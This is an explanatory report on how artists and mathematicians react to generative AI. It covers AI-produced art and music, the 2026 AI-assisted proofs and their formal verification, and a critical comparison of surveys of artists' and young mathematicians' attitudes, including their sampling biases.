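# How artists and mathematicians feel about generative AI: enthusiasm, grief and the fear of being out-performed

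## What can AI now do in art and mathematics?

Generative AI is software, trained on large collections of human work, that produces new text, images, music, computer code or mathematical proofs on request. It reached the general public in 2022, mainly as a way of making pictures. By late 2026 it was producing songs and prose that audiences often could not tell from a person's, and it had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, one of them for more than 150 years. Artists (here including illustrators, writers, musicians and other makers) and mathematicians have reacted with delight, dread or sometimes both.

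Artists and mathematicians tend to enter their professions for love of the work, and then come to describe themselves by it. Both groups have a strong professional identity, which is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a profession and being good at its work. But AI has affected the two groups differently.

### Pictures, songs and prose

Image generators came first, in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April, the start-up Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August as a file that anyone could download and run. Users typed a description and got a picture within a minute or so. Hands had too many fingers and lettering was gibberish, but by the end of that summer Jason Allen, who makes tabletop games, had won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with an image he made with Midjourney. ChatGPT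 followed in November and could write prose, and by 2024 services such as Suno and Udio could turn a line or two of description into a finished song with vocals.

In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published a listening test that the polling firm Ipsos had run for it with 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants heard three tracks, two wholly AI-generated and one by human musicians, and 97% failed to tell which was which. Passing seems to have required identifying all three tracks correctly, so the 97% could include listeners with some ability to hear the difference. Deezer also promotes its own software for detecting AI tracks, so it benefits from a finding that people can't reliably detect them by ear. But random guessing would have produced a pass rate well above 3%, which suggests that many listeners mistook an AI track for the human one.

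Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a harder test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They collected short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, some written by people with graduate training in creative writing and some by AI models, and 159 readers chose between pairs without knowing the source. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI passages, strongly for faithfulness to the style and more modestly for the quality of the writing. So the prose people usually get from a chatbot is a poor guide to what the technology can do when it is trained on a single writer.

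That may be why opinions of AI writing differ so much. Alberto (2026), an essayist who writes about AI, still calls the essays that language models produce terrible, and finds it strange that the same models do superb mathematics. His explanation is that correct proofs are easy to recognise, so companies can train models by rewarding right answers, while nobody can write down a test for a good essay. That seems right, though incomplete. It also means that "better than a human" has a fairly definite sense in mathematics, while in art it usually means that a certain group of readers or listeners preferred one thing to another on a certain day.

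### Mathematics in 2026

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. Settling a conjecture requires either a proof that it always holds or a counterexample, a single case in which it fails.

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* pointed out that these are puzzles with known answers. By February 2026, models had solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. Mathematicians had chosen questions whose answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The results were useful and publishable, but not famous.

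On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A suitably rescaled grid does a little better, with *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in this exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in any arrangement. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014. To build these arrangements, the model replaced the number system behind the grid with far more elaborate ones from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that subject knew these systems well but had not expected them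 to matter for this problem.

OpenAI was trying the model on a collection of Erdős's questions, not on this problem in particular, and had not built it for mathematics. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) then presented a shorter and somewhat more general version of the proof that a trained reader can follow. Such work can be called "proof digestion", which means turning a correct proof into something people understand, explain and build on.

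The Jacobian conjecture was disproved on 19 July. It concerns polynomial maps, which use addition and multiplication to move each point of a space to another point. Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939 that if such a map never folds or crushes the space around any point (precisely, if its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere), then another polynomial map can undo it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, gave the problem to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and posted a counterexample on X.

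The formula fits in a single post, and Gao (2026) gives it in full in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can check the collision by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently verified the counterexample by computer and showed that the conjecture fails in every dimension from three upwards. It remains open in two dimensions.

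On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results. Alberto quotes the company's estimate that they would have cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof for the first of the year's million-dollar problems, one of the Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. The problem asks whether a fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations must stay smooth if it starts out smooth, and the proof shows that it need not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on it under the direction of the company's mathematicians. In the flow they found, a vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, as Smithsonian magazine (2026) put it, until the speeds become infinite.

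Scientific American explained that that proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, a term most experts leave out when they state the problem. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution that needs no outside force.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on some 370 open problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, and succeeded on a little under one in ten.

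The Riemann hypothesis came last. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, all lie on one line, which amounts to saying that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge found a proof by working with Claude and released it on 20 November, the same day as the new Navier–Stokes result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, probably more than people have ever written in the language it uses.

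### What a computer check settles

The Riemann proof is a formal proof, written in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step. Ordinary mathematical proofs are written for experts, who fill in small gaps as they read and sometimes miss large ones. A formal proof has no such gaps, but it can raise other worries. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows how volunteers dealt with them in about a day.

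Human experts first had to confirm that the statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis, and they had already vetted the wording for Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Dozens of people then compiled the code on their own machines. Two tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's 17 million lines with Mathlib's version and found them identical. Finally, several independent programs checked the proof itself, including two that have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof. These checks leave no serious doubt that the result is correct.

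It is harder to say why the proof is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no paper for people to read, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In July the mathematician Terence Tao had told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that the field was very close to having a major result that "no human can understand and explain", and one arrived four months later. The year's results differ a good deal in how easily people can follow them. The Jacobian counterexample takes minutes to confirm, nine mathematicians digested the unit distance proof almost at once, and the Riemann proof may take years to understand.

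### How each profession awards work and credit

Most working artists make a living by selling their work, whether through commissions, salaries or royalties, and many also teach. They are credited by name and known for a recognisable style, which is why an art director hires one illustrator rather than another. Copyright protects particular works but doesn't stop anyone from imitating a style. This mattered less when the imitators were human and therefore slow. Melissa Heikkilä reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art* (2022) that Stable Diffusion users had already put the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, into around 93,000 prompts.

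Universities pay mathematicians, who sell almost none of their work. A young mathematician gets a permanent post largely by being the first to prove results. Priority, the credit for proving a result first, is close to winner-takes-all, so someone who independently finds the same proof a month later may have nothing to publish. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, judged that any one of the summer's big results would have been enough a few months earlier to win a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job.

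Generative AI threatens illustrators and mathematicians in different ways. An illustrator can still sell a painting of a dragon after AI has produced one, but buyers may choose the cheaper picture (how far they have done so is a question for labour-market evidence). A mathematician working on an open problem can lose years of work overnight if AI solves it first, even if universities keep all their staff. This loss falls hardest on beginners, who have no reputation yet and whose supervisors traditionally start them on the kind of tractable problem that AI now solves.

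Priority also becomes hard to assign when a person and a model work together. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, asked about a proof idea that came up in his team's exchanges with a Google model, "Who is that idea due to?" The Navier–Stokes proof raised the same question with more at stake. The European Mathematical Society noted in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the forced version of the problem with Anthropic's models for about a year. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen it.

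### Attitudes, feelings and behaviour

Evidence about how people respond to what AI can now do covers attitudes, feelings and behaviour, which are easily confused. An attitude is a judgement, such as the view that AI will harm one's profession. A feeling is an emotion, such as dread or excitement. Behaviour is what a person does, such as buying a subscription, changing jobs or declining to use the software. A person's attitudes, feelings and behaviour may not match. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and he was pessimistic about the future of the profession. He had also just joined OpenAI to work on safety. A survey that asked him only whether AI was good for mathematics would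 have missed most of this, and so would a count of mathematicians who work for AI companies.

The results also depend on who answers. For that article the reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress and found many of them more optimistic than he had expected. They were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach, and mathematicians who travel to the field's most prestigious meeting may well be more secure than those who stay at home. Open questionnaires also suffer from self-selection, because people with strong views are more likely to reply. An illustrator who is furious about image generators has more reason to spend twenty minutes on a survey about them than one who is indifferent.

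## What do artists say in surveys, and why do the surveys disagree?

Two surveys from 2026 found very different attitudes to AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) and found that 99% disliked generative AI (92% strongly) and 85% never used it in their work. In Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), 86% of creatives called AI positive for their work and 38% used it daily. Jiang's team collected its answers between October 2025 and January 2026 and Adobe published in June, so a change in attitudes over time is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

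Adobe's headline figures need some correction. Its full report sorts respondents into four groups: "AI champions" (25%), "enthusiastic converts" (24%), a "pragmatic middle" (41%) and "deliberate skeptics" (10%). The 86% applies only to the pragmatic middle. When the four groups are combined, between 76% and 86% of respondents found AI positive, and about 30% used it daily. The headline 38% is close to the average for the four kinds of US professional that Adobe lists, so it may leave out the British and Japanese respondents. The corrected figures are still very far from Jiang's.

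### How each survey found its artists

Harry Jiang, an illustrator and researcher, recruited 35 people by handing out flyers at a convention for professional visual artists and asking artists he trusted to pass the survey on. The other 343 came through social media, where artists in his network shared a screening form on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. Applicants had to show that they were professionals, usually with a portfolio, before they received a personal link. None of the respondents were paid.

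The portfolio check kept out impostors and bots, but it couldn't ensure that the sample was typical of the profession. Respondents included illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists. The survey defined "professional" loosely, as anyone who had ever earned money from visual art, though three quarters of the respondents lived mainly on their art.

Adobe surveyed nearly 2,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Some were professionals in graphic design, illustration, photography or video. Others were "creators", a looser category of people who make and publish their own work. Adobe's chart of creators by age starts at 13. The Directions Group, a market research company, ran the fieldwork, but Adobe does not say in its note on method where the company found respondents. The survey excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI. This would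 have raised the figures for use by removing some non-users, but it would not have removed well-informed opponents.

The mix of occupations explains only a little of the gap. Among the US illustrators and artists in Adobe's sample, 42% were excited about AI, 25% were sceptical or opposed, and 34% used it daily. They were less enthusiastic than Adobe's graphic designers, but far less hostile than Jiang's respondents.

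Jiang's sample was also unusual in that about two thirds of the respondents identified as LGBTQ+, 19% as transgender and 25% as disabled. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey of more than 700 people in the United States in which transgender, nonbinary and disabled people had significantly worse opinions of AI than others did. The make-up of Jiang's sample can't by itself have produced the 99%, though. More than half of the respondents were neither transgender nor disabled. Only about four of the 378 did not dislike generative AI, so even if all four were in that group, well over 90% of the group disliked it.

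The remaining factor is the invitation. It included the survey's subject and spread from artist to artist, starting with one illustrator's acquaintances, and people who know each other tend to share opinions.

### What self-selection does to a percentage

Self-selection can greatly distort a survey's result. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, 300 of whom oppose generative AI. Half of the opponents answer a survey about it, but only a tenth of the other 700 do. The researchers receive 150 answers from opponents and 70 from everyone else, so opponents make up 68% of the sample but only 30% of the profession. A larger survey would not fix this. With 100,000 members and the same reply rates, the result would still be 68%, and the much smaller margin of error would make it look more convincing.

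More generally, if a share *p* of a profession dislikes generative AI, and those people are *r* times as likely as others to end up in the sample, their share of the sample is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). If they were five times as likely to take part, about 95% of the profession would have to dislike generative AI to produce Jiang's 99%. If only half the profession disliked it, those who did would have to be 99 times as likely as others to take part.

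The ratio *r* includes both the chance of seeing the form and the willingness to fill it in. A ratio of 99 seems absurd if it reflects willingness alone, but a link that circulates among friends who loathe image generators may hardly ever reach an illustrator who enjoys Midjourney. So the 99% is good evidence that a large community of working artists detests generative AI almost unanimously, but poor evidence of how much of the profession belongs to that community.

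Jiang and colleagues do not claim that their survey represents all professional visual artists. They note that most respondents lived in the United States (218), Europe (80) or Canada (38), that the survey was in English, and that Jiang's own network shaped who saw it. They also say that presenting the survey as a study of workplace effects may have attracted people with strong and negative views and put off those who felt neutral or positive.

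Another survey's invitation creates the same problem. SMU DataArts, a US centre for research on the arts, is surveying people who work in theatre, dance and live music about generative AI, and its invitation is addressed "particularly" to those whose livelihood the technology may affect. This is a sensible way to learn about harm, but it would be a mistake to read the resulting percentages as the views of performers in general.

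### What they asked, and who paid

The two questionnaires also asked different things. Jiang's team asked whether respondents liked generative AI and how it had affected their jobs and careers. Adobe asked about "AI", which is broader. As Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* points out, most digital art software now includes some kind of AI, and much of it has little to do with generating pictures from text. A photographer who lets software tidy up a background could reasonably tell Adobe that she uses AI every day and tell Jiang that she never uses generative AI.

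Adobe also asked whether AI had made people's work more satisfying, more efficient or better. An illustrator who thinks the technology is built on theft may still admit that it saves her an hour a week. Her honest answers would count as positive in Adobe's tables and as strong dislike in Jiang's.

Adobe also has a financial interest in the results. It makes Photoshop and sells generative AI as part of its software, so it gains if artists believe that their colleagues have accepted AI. Its own research staff designed the survey with a company called Bond Brand Loyalty, and the report describes the undecided 41% as "still reachable", as a sales department might describe potential customers. This doesn't make the numbers false, and Adobe did publish some unfavorable ones, including that only 39% of its US professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI. But Adobe chose the questions and the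 headlines. Its summary and its full report also attach the same 86% to different groups of people, and the summary uses the more flattering version.

Jiang's team had no product to sell, but it did have a position on AI. Its paper asks other researchers to help artists avoid AI and to stop designing "better" AI for them. Among its respondents, one illustrator had already dropped Adobe's software for fear that it would use clients' work as training data, and a graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop to keep new features out.

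A useful check would be a survey that recruited people for some other reason, such as the polling company Gallup's standing panel of US workers, which covers many subjects. Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that roughly one in four employees in artistic occupations use AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall, so artists are fairly ordinary in this respect. The group ranges from composers to art directors, and a panel of employees may miss the freelance illustrators who filled Jiang's sample. It is still probably the best available guide to how much the typical salaried artist uses AI, though it is less useful for judging whether they like it.

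### Using AI without liking it

In most other surveys, many artists use AI but think badly of it, a combination that neither Jiang's headline nor Adobe's suggests.

In late 2025, the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a US non-profit that follows the careers of arts graduates, ran a survey on AI and work. More than 2,000 art and design graduates from over 100 colleges and universities replied. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI*, 90% expressed scepticism about what AI produces, and their worries included copyright, privacy and the environment. Creative Bloq reports that 52% already used AI professionally, so at least 42% were both sceptics and users. The survey recruited people by what they had studied, which is a better basis than recruiting through chains of friends, though graduates who cared about AI were presumably still more likely to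 reply. The sample also includes architects and others whose work moved onto computers long ago, and the project found that such people were more likely to use AI.

A British survey has the same shape with larger numbers. In DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), 94% of UK creatives used AI somewhere in their process and 42% relied on it daily. Yet 78% believed it was making creative work feel soulless, and only 11% considered machine-made work creatively valid. The sample was 500 people, according to Dezeen, which adds that just 52% of the designers used AI. These figures fit together only if designers were a small minority. If 48% of designers are non-users and only 6% of the whole sample are, then designers can't be more than about an eighth of it, or some 60 people. The headline about "four in five designers" would then rest on those 60. (Another possibility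 is that the 94% and the 52% answer different questions, which would be no more reassuring.)

Surveys cover musicians less well. Intelligibberish's *AI Creative Tools in 2026* (2026), a blog post, reports a survey of music producers by the audio software company Sonarworks in which only 20% described their feelings about AI as positive. The rest were split about equally between neutral and negative, though many of them used AI anyway. This account is second-hand and deserves little weight by itself, but it is consistent with the better surveys.

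Artists already had mixed feelings in the early days of image generators. For *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023. They recruited about half through social media, flyers and emails to artists' groups, and the other half through a commercial survey panel. They found that 62% agreed that AI models were a threat to art workers, 45% that they were a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 28% would be expected to hold both, so artists who saw a threat were only somewhat less likely to see a benefit.

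Opinion of generative AI in the games industry has been getting worse. The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveys people in the industry every year, and more than 2,300 responded for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of these, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Among visual and technical artists, the figure was 64%. Only 7% of all respondents saw a positive impact, according to GDC's summary.

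The rise calls for some caution because the organisers redesigned the survey for 2026. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs* quotes the project's leader as wanting to represent the whole business of making and selling games, and the respondents included marketers, executives and investors. 80 Level reports that 58% of people at publishing, support and marketing firms used AI tools, compared with 30% at game studios, and that upper management used them more than junior staff did (47% against 29%). If people on the business side also think better of AI, including more of them probably made the 2026 result milder.

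TechSpot reports that 36% of the respondents used generative AI in their jobs. Since only 7% thought it was good for the industry, at least four in five of the users did not think so. One developer would rather "quit the industry" than use it. Others with similar views used it anyway, and Wccftech reports that some of the critics believed they had no choice. Any count of adopters includes these reluctant users.

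GDC asked about the industry, while Adobe asked about people's own work. This difference probably matters a good deal, because a tool can help the person who uses it and still hurt the trade as a whole. A creative director in an interview study by Anthropic (2025) said "my gain is another creative's loss". AI pictures had replaced a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day.

Answers depend just as much on which task the question is about. *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, published by the University of Cambridge in November 2025, reports Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists, along with 74 literary agents and other people in fiction publishing. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI would likely end up replacing their work entirely, and a third used it. Among the same novelists, 97% felt extremely negative about AI writing a whole novel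 and 87% about it writing even short passages, but only 43% felt that way about using it for editing and 30% about using it to look up facts. Writers who are asked only whether they like AI have to decide for themselves which of these tasks to think about.

### The stigma of admitting it

All figures on AI use depend on people admitting to it, and many artists would rather not. Stigma was one of the main themes of Anthropic's study, in which a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 1,250 working people in December 2025 or shortly before. They included 125 creatives, nearly half of them writers and about a fifth visual artists. Of the creatives, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved their work, but 70% also mentioned trying to manage what their peers would think. One map artist did not want their business linked to AI "and the stigma that surrounds it".

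Social stigma may be less specific to artists than it sounds, since 69% of Anthropic's general sample of 1,000 workers also mentioned it. One fact-checker in that sample kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and no longer told anyone about their own methods.

Artists, though, can lose work if people find out they use AI. A scientific illustrator told Jiang's team that being caught with AI art was "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the artist immediately. Conventions often ban AI work from the halls where artists sell prints. A music producer in the Sonarworks survey complained that everybody believes AI gives them a professional edge, and yet "you are somehow a villain if you use it".

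People who have never used the software also face suspicion. Some of Jiang's respondents had seen artists face false accusations, and one now recorded the making of most pieces as proof. Another described the pressure of "proving you are a real person now". Several novelists in Collett's survey worried that mere suspicion of AI use could damage their reputations.

Inside companies, artists often face the opposite pressure, to use AI. About a third of Jiang's respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged AI, about a third had bosses or clients who discouraged it, and the rest got neither message, or got both from different employers. Encouragement came mostly from employers and discouragement mostly from clients. One respondent's former boss had warned that employees needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company. So a staff designer may exaggerate her AI use when she is at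 work and play it down among friends who draw for a living.

The way participants were recruited and questioned probably skewed each survey's results. Jiang's respondents had shown their portfolios and received personal links from a research team led by a fellow illustrator, in a community where using AI can end a career. Anyone who secretly used an image generator therefore had a reason to answer "never" or leave the survey. Anthropic, which like Adobe sells generative AI, found its participants on crowdworking platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay. The company acknowledges that this may have favoured people who are experienced with AI or well disposed to it, and that talking to an AI about AI may have changed what they said.

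Still, the interviews revealed details that a questionnaire would probably miss. All 125 creatives wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described moments when they hadn't. One artist attributed 60% of the ideas to AI and 40% to themselves, and a musician hated to admit that a plug-in had most of the control. People who are uneasy about how much they use AI may understate it, both to researchers and to themselves.

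### Where the samples agree

The surveys disagree most about how many artists use AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Opinion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly through social media | 15% ever use it for work | 99% dislike it |
| University of Cambridge | 258 UK novelists | 33% use it in their writing process | 51% expect it to replace their work |
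| GDC | Over 2,300 people in the games industry | 36% use it for work | 52% call its impact on the industry negative |
| Hyperallergic, on arts graduates | Over 2,000 US graduates | About half use it professionally | 90% sceptical of its output |
| Adobe | Nearly 2,000 professionals and creators in three countries | About 30% use it daily | 76–86% find it positive for their work |
| DIGIT Lab | 500 UK creatives | 94% use it somewhere in their process | 78% say it makes creative work feel soulless |

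Some of the disagreement comes from the wording, since "daily" is a far stricter test than "somewhere in their process". Much of the rest comes from who answered. Creative Bloq noticed this in 2025. A survey by the design marketplace Envato found that nearly half of creative professionals used AI daily, while one by Poliigon, which sells materials for 3D artists, found that its respondents avoided image generators.

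Respondents agree much more about consent. In Adobe's sample, 97% of the deliberate skeptics and 92% of the pragmatic middle, most of whom used AI every week, believed that companies should not train AI on artists' work without permission. Among the enthusiastic converts, 68% were concerned about copyright. In the Cambridge survey, 86% of all respondents preferred an "opt-in" rule, under which a company must get permission and pay before it uses a book, and 93% of the novelists would probably or definitely withdraw their work if the law let them. In 2023, 80% of the artists whom Lovato's team surveyed wanted companies to disclose in detail which pictures they had trained on, a related but weaker demand than consent.

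The demand for consent is strikingly widespread, shared by novelists and photographers, and by people who use AI weekly and people who refuse to use it. But it is easy to agree with a principle in a questionnaire, and the demand suits the marketing of Adobe, which has advertised its own image generator as trained on licensed pictures. Respondents agree less about payment. About half of Lovato's respondents did not need any compensation, and 18% would have donated their work for training, but the most popular answer was that for-profit companies should not profit from it. Half of the Cambridge novelists wanted a writers' union or similar body to sell licences for them.

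The surveys also broadly agree that artists who use AI do so mainly for research, ideas and chores, and that far fewer use it to produce finished work. Of the game workers who used it, 81% used it for research or brainstorming and only 19% used it to generate material for the game itself. Adobe's respondents used it most for finding references and coming up with ideas, the novelists for looking things up, and the artists in Gallup's panel for exploring ideas. The few users among Jiang's respondents tended to want help with chores such as marketing keywords and meeting transcripts.

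Nobody yet knows how many artists oppose generative AI. In surveys of illustrators, the figure ranges from the 25% of Adobe's US sample who were sceptical of it or against it to the 99% of Jiang's who disliked it, and reweighting will not reconcile them. The *National Survey of Artists* by Rugg, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used a better method. Researchers at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, looked for artists by screening the US adult population, so people's feelings about AI did not affect whether they heard of the survey. They asked about artistic practice, jobs, money and health. Adding a few questions about AI to the next round would do more to settle the question than surveying another thousand volunteers from social media.

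## What do mathematicians say in surveys and interviews?

Researchers have surveyed mathematicians about AI far less often than artists, and the most detailed survey covers only the youngest part of the profession. Dora Woodruff and two other mathematics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it on 29 October 2026. They received anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a PhD) at almost 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. The answers were much gloomier than what mathematicians had told interviewers during 2025 and at the Philadelphia congress in July 2026. Mathematicians may have become gloomier over the year, or the interviewers may have talked to different people.

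### What the young mathematicians answered

Woodruff's team had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, says they wanted to write the department a letter about the trouble AI was causing, and that the questionnaire spread to other universities. Most public statements about AI and mathematics had come from Fields medallists, company executives and senior professors, who do not have to find a job in the next few years.

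*AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) both report the main results, which all point in the same direction.

| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track post (one that can become permanent) | 76.3% expect AI to make it harder | 6.9% expect AI to make it easier |
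| Motivation to do research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | 76.5% would be unhappy | 6 people would be "very happy" |

In addition, 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI. Only 8% had decided to do so, and 56% were undecided. (Radar Digital's wording leaves it open whether the last two figures are shares of everyone or of the 81%, but fewer than one in ten had decided either way.)

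Respondents had a better opinion of the software than of the effects they expected it to have. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them like using AI but don't expect it to make a tenure-track post easier to get. One respondent explained the pessimism about jobs by saying that a university can spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc or $2,000 on computing for a professor's AI. Nearly 70% also worried that money for pure mathematics was moving to private AI laboratories.

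Most respondents used AI anyway. Among those who described their uses, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for mistakes and 54% had it prove particular results, but only 13% had used it to produce a complete proof. PhD students in other sciences make a similar distinction in what they approve of. *Nature*'s 2025 survey of graduate students received replies from 3,785 volunteers in 107 countries, and *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) shows that they leaned towards accepting AI for tracking and summarising papers and against it for designing experiments, analysing data or writing articles. The young mathematicians who had AI prove results were using it for a more central part of their work than these students tended to accept.

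According to DeepTech, more than 60% also bought AI subscriptions with their own money. About 17% of the 268, or some 45 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, which is a lot on a student stipend. Since more than half disliked using AI for research, at least one in seven or so must be paying for something they dislike, again assuming that most people answered both questions. DeepTech attributes the spending mainly to fear of falling behind colleagues who publish faster with AI. This is plausible, but the percentages don't show how many people paid because they felt they had to and how many paid because they love the software.

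In written comments, some respondents described changes in how they worked with senior colleagues. One said that their supervisor often answered questions by telling them to ask AI instead. Another kept receiving AI-generated proofs from professors who wanted them checked. More than half of respondents rated their departments' handling of AI as poor, and some had stopped discussing unfinished work for fear that a colleague with a good model would finish it first. In a Scientific American interview cited by DeepTech, Woodruff described a young colleague who felt useless.

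### Why they chose mathematics

Woodruff's team asked respondents why they had gone into mathematics. The most common reasons were to understand a subject deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. The number theorist Barry Mazur thought that people in search of beauty were more often in search of understanding, a remark Panidapu uses as an epigraph in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*.

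More than half of respondents would rather leave mathematics than stay if the only work left were proof digestion, which means making AI's proofs understandable to people. This is surprising given this ranking, because those who came to mathematics for understanding might be expected to like such work.

One respondent's comparison of an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops suggests why many don't. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley below will not know why the bridge has to stand where it does. On this view, mathematicians come to understand a result largely by searching for its proof, and much less by reading a finished one. Respondents may therefore have ranked "solving problems" third because they saw it as the way to reach the first two goals, in which case losing it would be more serious than its rank implies.

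Others had practical objections. They doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young people to explain machine-made proofs, and they expected AI to take over the explaining as well. So the majority who would leave probably includes some people who would enjoy proof digestion but don't believe that it would be a secure job. The question also described an extreme case, in which nothing else remained. It tells us little about how many would accept a career that was half digestion and half research. (Whether digestion is a worthwhile job is a separate question from whether 25-year-olds want it.)

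### How to read the percentages

Many of the survey's percentages leave out people who skipped the question. Radar Digital says so for the figures on tenure, liking AI and having one's problem solved. The headline figure of 69.9% for staying in academia must also leave some people out, because no whole number of people out of 268 gives that percentage (187 would be 69.8% and 188 would be 70.1%). This could matter a little. If 249 people answered, for example, then 174 reported a lower chance of staying, which is 65% of the full sample.

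Romero reports that 86 people, or 32% of all 268 respondents, would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on. The 76.5% figure is higher because it includes everyone who would be unhappy to any degree, and it is a share of only those who answered the question. It represents at most 205 people, so at least two in five of the unhappy chose the strongest answer available.

The question about staying in academia covered only the direction of change, not its size, so a student whose estimate fell from 90% to 85% would have given the same answer as one whose estimate fell from 90% to 10%. The 69.9% figure therefore doesn't mean that 70% of young mathematicians are about to leave, or even that they expect to. Romero makes this point too, though he also calls the chart a sign of "what a dying field looks like". The 8% who had decided to change their plans are a better guide to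 departures, though some of them may change their minds.

Mathematicians have always hated losing a problem to somebody else, so the answers about AI solving one's own problem are hard to interpret without a comparison. Woodruff's team did not ask how respondents would feel if a human rival solved it, so we can't tell how much of their unhappiness had to do with AI. Losing to AI may hurt more because the AI may have spent only an hour on the problem, or less because nobody gets the job that the loser wanted.

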